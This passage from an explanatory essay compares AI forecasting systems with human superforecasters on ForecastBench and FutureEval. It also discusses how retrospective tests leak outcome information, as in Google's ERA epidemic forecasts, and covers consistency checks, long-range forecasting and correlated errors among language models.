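The design favours people in another way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The complaint is fair for many entries, but copying can't explain Cassi's score of −0.022, which reflects either skill or luck. A system that copied the price in the question would get an index of 70.9, and one that looked up the price on the due date would get an adjusted score of exactly zero. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one explained a forecast by writing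 that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

Another objection is that the questions are unlike those that decision-makers ask. Good Judgment's examples include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. It cites a better test, a Financial Times comparison on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they kept the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. But when an event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 90% by only 0.01 on the Brier score. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so it would take many years to distinguish skill from luck on these decisions.

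The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that the results of one more round would also go out of date, and proposed a continuing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts side by side.

### FutureEval

FutureEval meets part of that demand, because people answer new questions each season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions about politics, business, science and other subjects. Bots had 90 minutes to answer each question. Ten Pros, people with excellent records on Metaculus, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could read one another's forecasts and comments, which the bots could not see.

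Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chooses those ten by their scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot cannot join the team through luck on the shared ones. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave it 80% and the bots 72%, the bots score −10.5. The table combines the spring results with those in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December.

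| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in spring.

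The 2026 results have made Good Judgment's argument out of date. When it wrote in July that Metaculus's Pros had led every contest "by a large margin", the latest published results were from 2025. At least one forecaster, Robert de Neufville, has publicly changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says they are now close, and notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August. He discloses that he works with Preseen, a company that makes one of those systems.

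ForecastBench and FutureEval use different questions, human forecasters and scoring rules, but on both, the best AI systems perform roughly as well as skilled people. Together, the results are good evidence of parity on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

### Why tests on past questions mislead

A live contest takes months, so developers often test systems on questions that have already resolved. They ask the system to forecast as if it were, say, March 2025, and compare its answer with what happened. This is quick and inexpensive, but information from after that date can leak into the forecast.

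A model tested on past questions may have learned the outcomes in training. Even if it has not, more recent training data can improve its forecasts. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, tested Claude Opus 5 on past questions and found no sign that it had learned the answers in training. But the company could not rule out that the model searched more effectively because its training data covered more of the recent news.

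Search is another way for outcomes to leak. A web page may keep its original date after someone adds the result. Search rankings can also reveal an outcome. If a small bank failed in April, a search in June may put an obscure March article about its finances at the top because many people linked to it after the failure.

Relatively few leaked answers can hide a real difference in skill. One model that ForecastBench tested in 2025 had a Brier score of 0.102, about 0.017 worse than the superforecasters. If it had found the answers to one in six typical questions and scored a perfect zero on them, its average would have fallen to 0.085 and it would have seemed to match the superforecasters.

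Hindsight also affects the choice of questions. Someone who writes questions in 2026 about events in 2024 will tend to ask about things that turned out to matter. Few people would have asked in advance whether a particular small bank would fail, so the existence of the question is a clue that it did. Restricting a test to questions that have resolved creates a similar clue. If the question "Will this happen before 2040?" has already resolved in 2026, the answer must be yes, so a system could get every such question right without knowing anything about the subject.

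Live testing removes these problems because the organisers fix the questions and collect the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, but luck can still affect the rankings. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new entries on dataset questions alone. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, three of the models had dropped below the superforecasters by April as more questions resolved. As with people, the more systems a contest includes, the more likely it is that one will come out ahead by luck.

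### Epidemic models written by AI

Epidemic forecasting offers an unusually clear example of a leak, because researchers could follow a retrospective test with a live one. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) system. A language model writes a program, ERA scores its output, and the model rewrites the program to improve the score. A search procedure selects which versions to develop further.

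The researchers used ERA to forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in the 2024–25 season for 52 US states and territories, from the current week to three weeks ahead. For each period, ERA chose the program that had worked best over the previous six weeks. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the ensemble from the CDC's hub, the modern equivalent of the Forecast Hub ensemble. The test was retrospective and used data available on 1 May 2025, after most of the season was over.

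Hospitals and states had revised many of their counts by then. If a state first reported 100 admissions and later corrected the figure to 200, the teams in the CDC's ensemble had to forecast from 100, while ERA could start from 200. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's forecasts and grouped them by how much the most recent count later changed. A ratio below 1 means ERA had less error than the ensemble.

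| Later revision to the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA had its largest advantage where the original count was badly wrong and none where it was nearly right. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of its total lead. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains virtually the whole improvement. They did not test this directly by rerunning ERA on the counts available each week, and ERA still did somewhat better where revisions were small. But the pattern is strong enough to make the original 11% improvement unreliable. Matching the ensemble would still be impressive for programs written by an AI system.

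Google then tested a revised system live in the 2025–26 season (Martinson, 2026, *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*). Each week, it submitted forecasts of COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus to the hubs before anyone knew the outcomes. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier test, report that the revised system topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. This result doesn't validate the earlier claim, because the revised system combined several programs instead of selecting one and the season was different. But it is much better evidence than the earlier test that AI can write excellent epidemic models, and it took only one season to collect.

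### Consistency checks

Nobody can score forecasts about 2035 until the outcomes are known. But an organiser can check an AI system's forecasts for contradictions straight away, because the system can answer thousands of related questions without getting tired or remembering its earlier answers.

Suppose a system gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving by 2035. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because if AGI arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035. We can measure the contradiction by how much money the system would be certain to lose if it had to trade at its own probabilities. A trader could sell the system a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, and buy from it a 25-cent ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035. She would gain at least 5 cents, because whenever she owed $1 on the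 first ticket, she would collect $1 on the second.

| When AGI arrives | Trader keeps from the sale and purchase | She receives | She pays out | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | $0.05 | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |
| 2031–2035 | $0.05 | $1 | $0 | $1.05 |
| After 2035 or never | $0.05 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

The system loses at least five cents whatever happens. Its total Brier score would also have been better if it had answered 27.5% to both questions, by 0.001 in the first and last cases and by 0.051 in the middle one.

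The same method works for other logical relations. The probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Suppose a system forecasts a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, and a 20% chance of a disaster if AGI arrives by then. Its forecast for both happening must then be 8%, so an answer of 15% would contradict the other two forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues automated this approach in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their software generates related questions, puts them to a system, and measures how much a trader could gain from contradictions in its forecasts. More consistent systems tended to be more accurate, as measured by Brier scores on resolved questions. That correlation is useful for screening systems, but it doesn't show that removing contradictions from a system's forecasts would make them more accurate, because a more capable model may both reason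 more carefully and know more about the world.

A consistent forecaster can also be badly wrong. Suppose a second system gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2035, and AGI arrives in 2029. Its Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.96. The first system, which contradicted itself by answering 30% and 25%, does better with 0.49 and 0.56. A developer could also remove that contradiction by automatically raising the 2035 figure to 30%, without adding any knowledge about AI. Contradictions are therefore a good reason to distrust a system's long-range forecasts, but consistency is only weak evidence that they are reliable.

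### From months to decades

Both contests test systems on short-horizon questions, and neither has shown whether the same systems would do well on questions about 2040. Alexander thinks the field should work on this kind of problem next, by learning how AI's success declines as questions become less traditional. One of his examples is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

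AI systems will probably forecast less well over longer horizons. A system that reads the news quickly, finds past frequencies and checks market prices will do well on next month's inflation figure, but those abilities help less when no past series or informed price exists. In about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the market has nearly settled them. Questions about AI in 2040 are much more open. As with human forecasters, success on short-range questions would be stronger evidence of long-range skill if those questions were good proxies for the long-range dispute.

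It is also unclear whose record a long-range forecast would belong to. Cassi refined its system between January and July 2026, and FutureEval lets developers change their bots during a season. A good record is therefore better evidence of a developer's ability to build forecasting systems than of any fixed system's skill. If a forecast about 2040 fails, the company's reputation will be at stake.

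An organiser can at least preserve the forecasts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, did this in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It published probabilities and explanations from three AI systems beside forecasts from experts and Metaculus, and kept questions visible after they had resolved. But one of the systems, Mantic, forecast on 16 June, while experts could answer until 27 July. Anyone scoring the forecasts later would have to allow for the almost six weeks of extra news the experts could have had.

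### Shared errors

Ten language models may not provide ten independent forecasts, because developers train them on much of the same text and the models find the same news when they search. In a test on matches in a football tournament, leading models agreed with one another far more often than they were right, and taking a majority vote did not improve the forecasts.

Market prices are another shared source of error. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench correlated above 0.95 with the market price. If the price is wrong, these forecasts will nearly all be wrong in the same direction. Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for correlated errors in the previous section.

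FutureEval shows that combining bots can still help a little. In spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of the best ten bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, largely because the extra bots were weaker. Some developers look for models that make different mistakes. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring, included xAI's Grok partly because its forecasts had a low correlation with those of the other models.

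An organiser who wants a panel of AI systems to forecast AI should first measure how often their errors coincide on resolved questions, and give less weight to their agreement if the correlation is high. The errors may be even more correlated on long-range questions, because the models were probably all trained on the same surveys, scenarios and essays about when AGI will arrive. If ten of them answer 2035, they may be repeating one opinion from that material.
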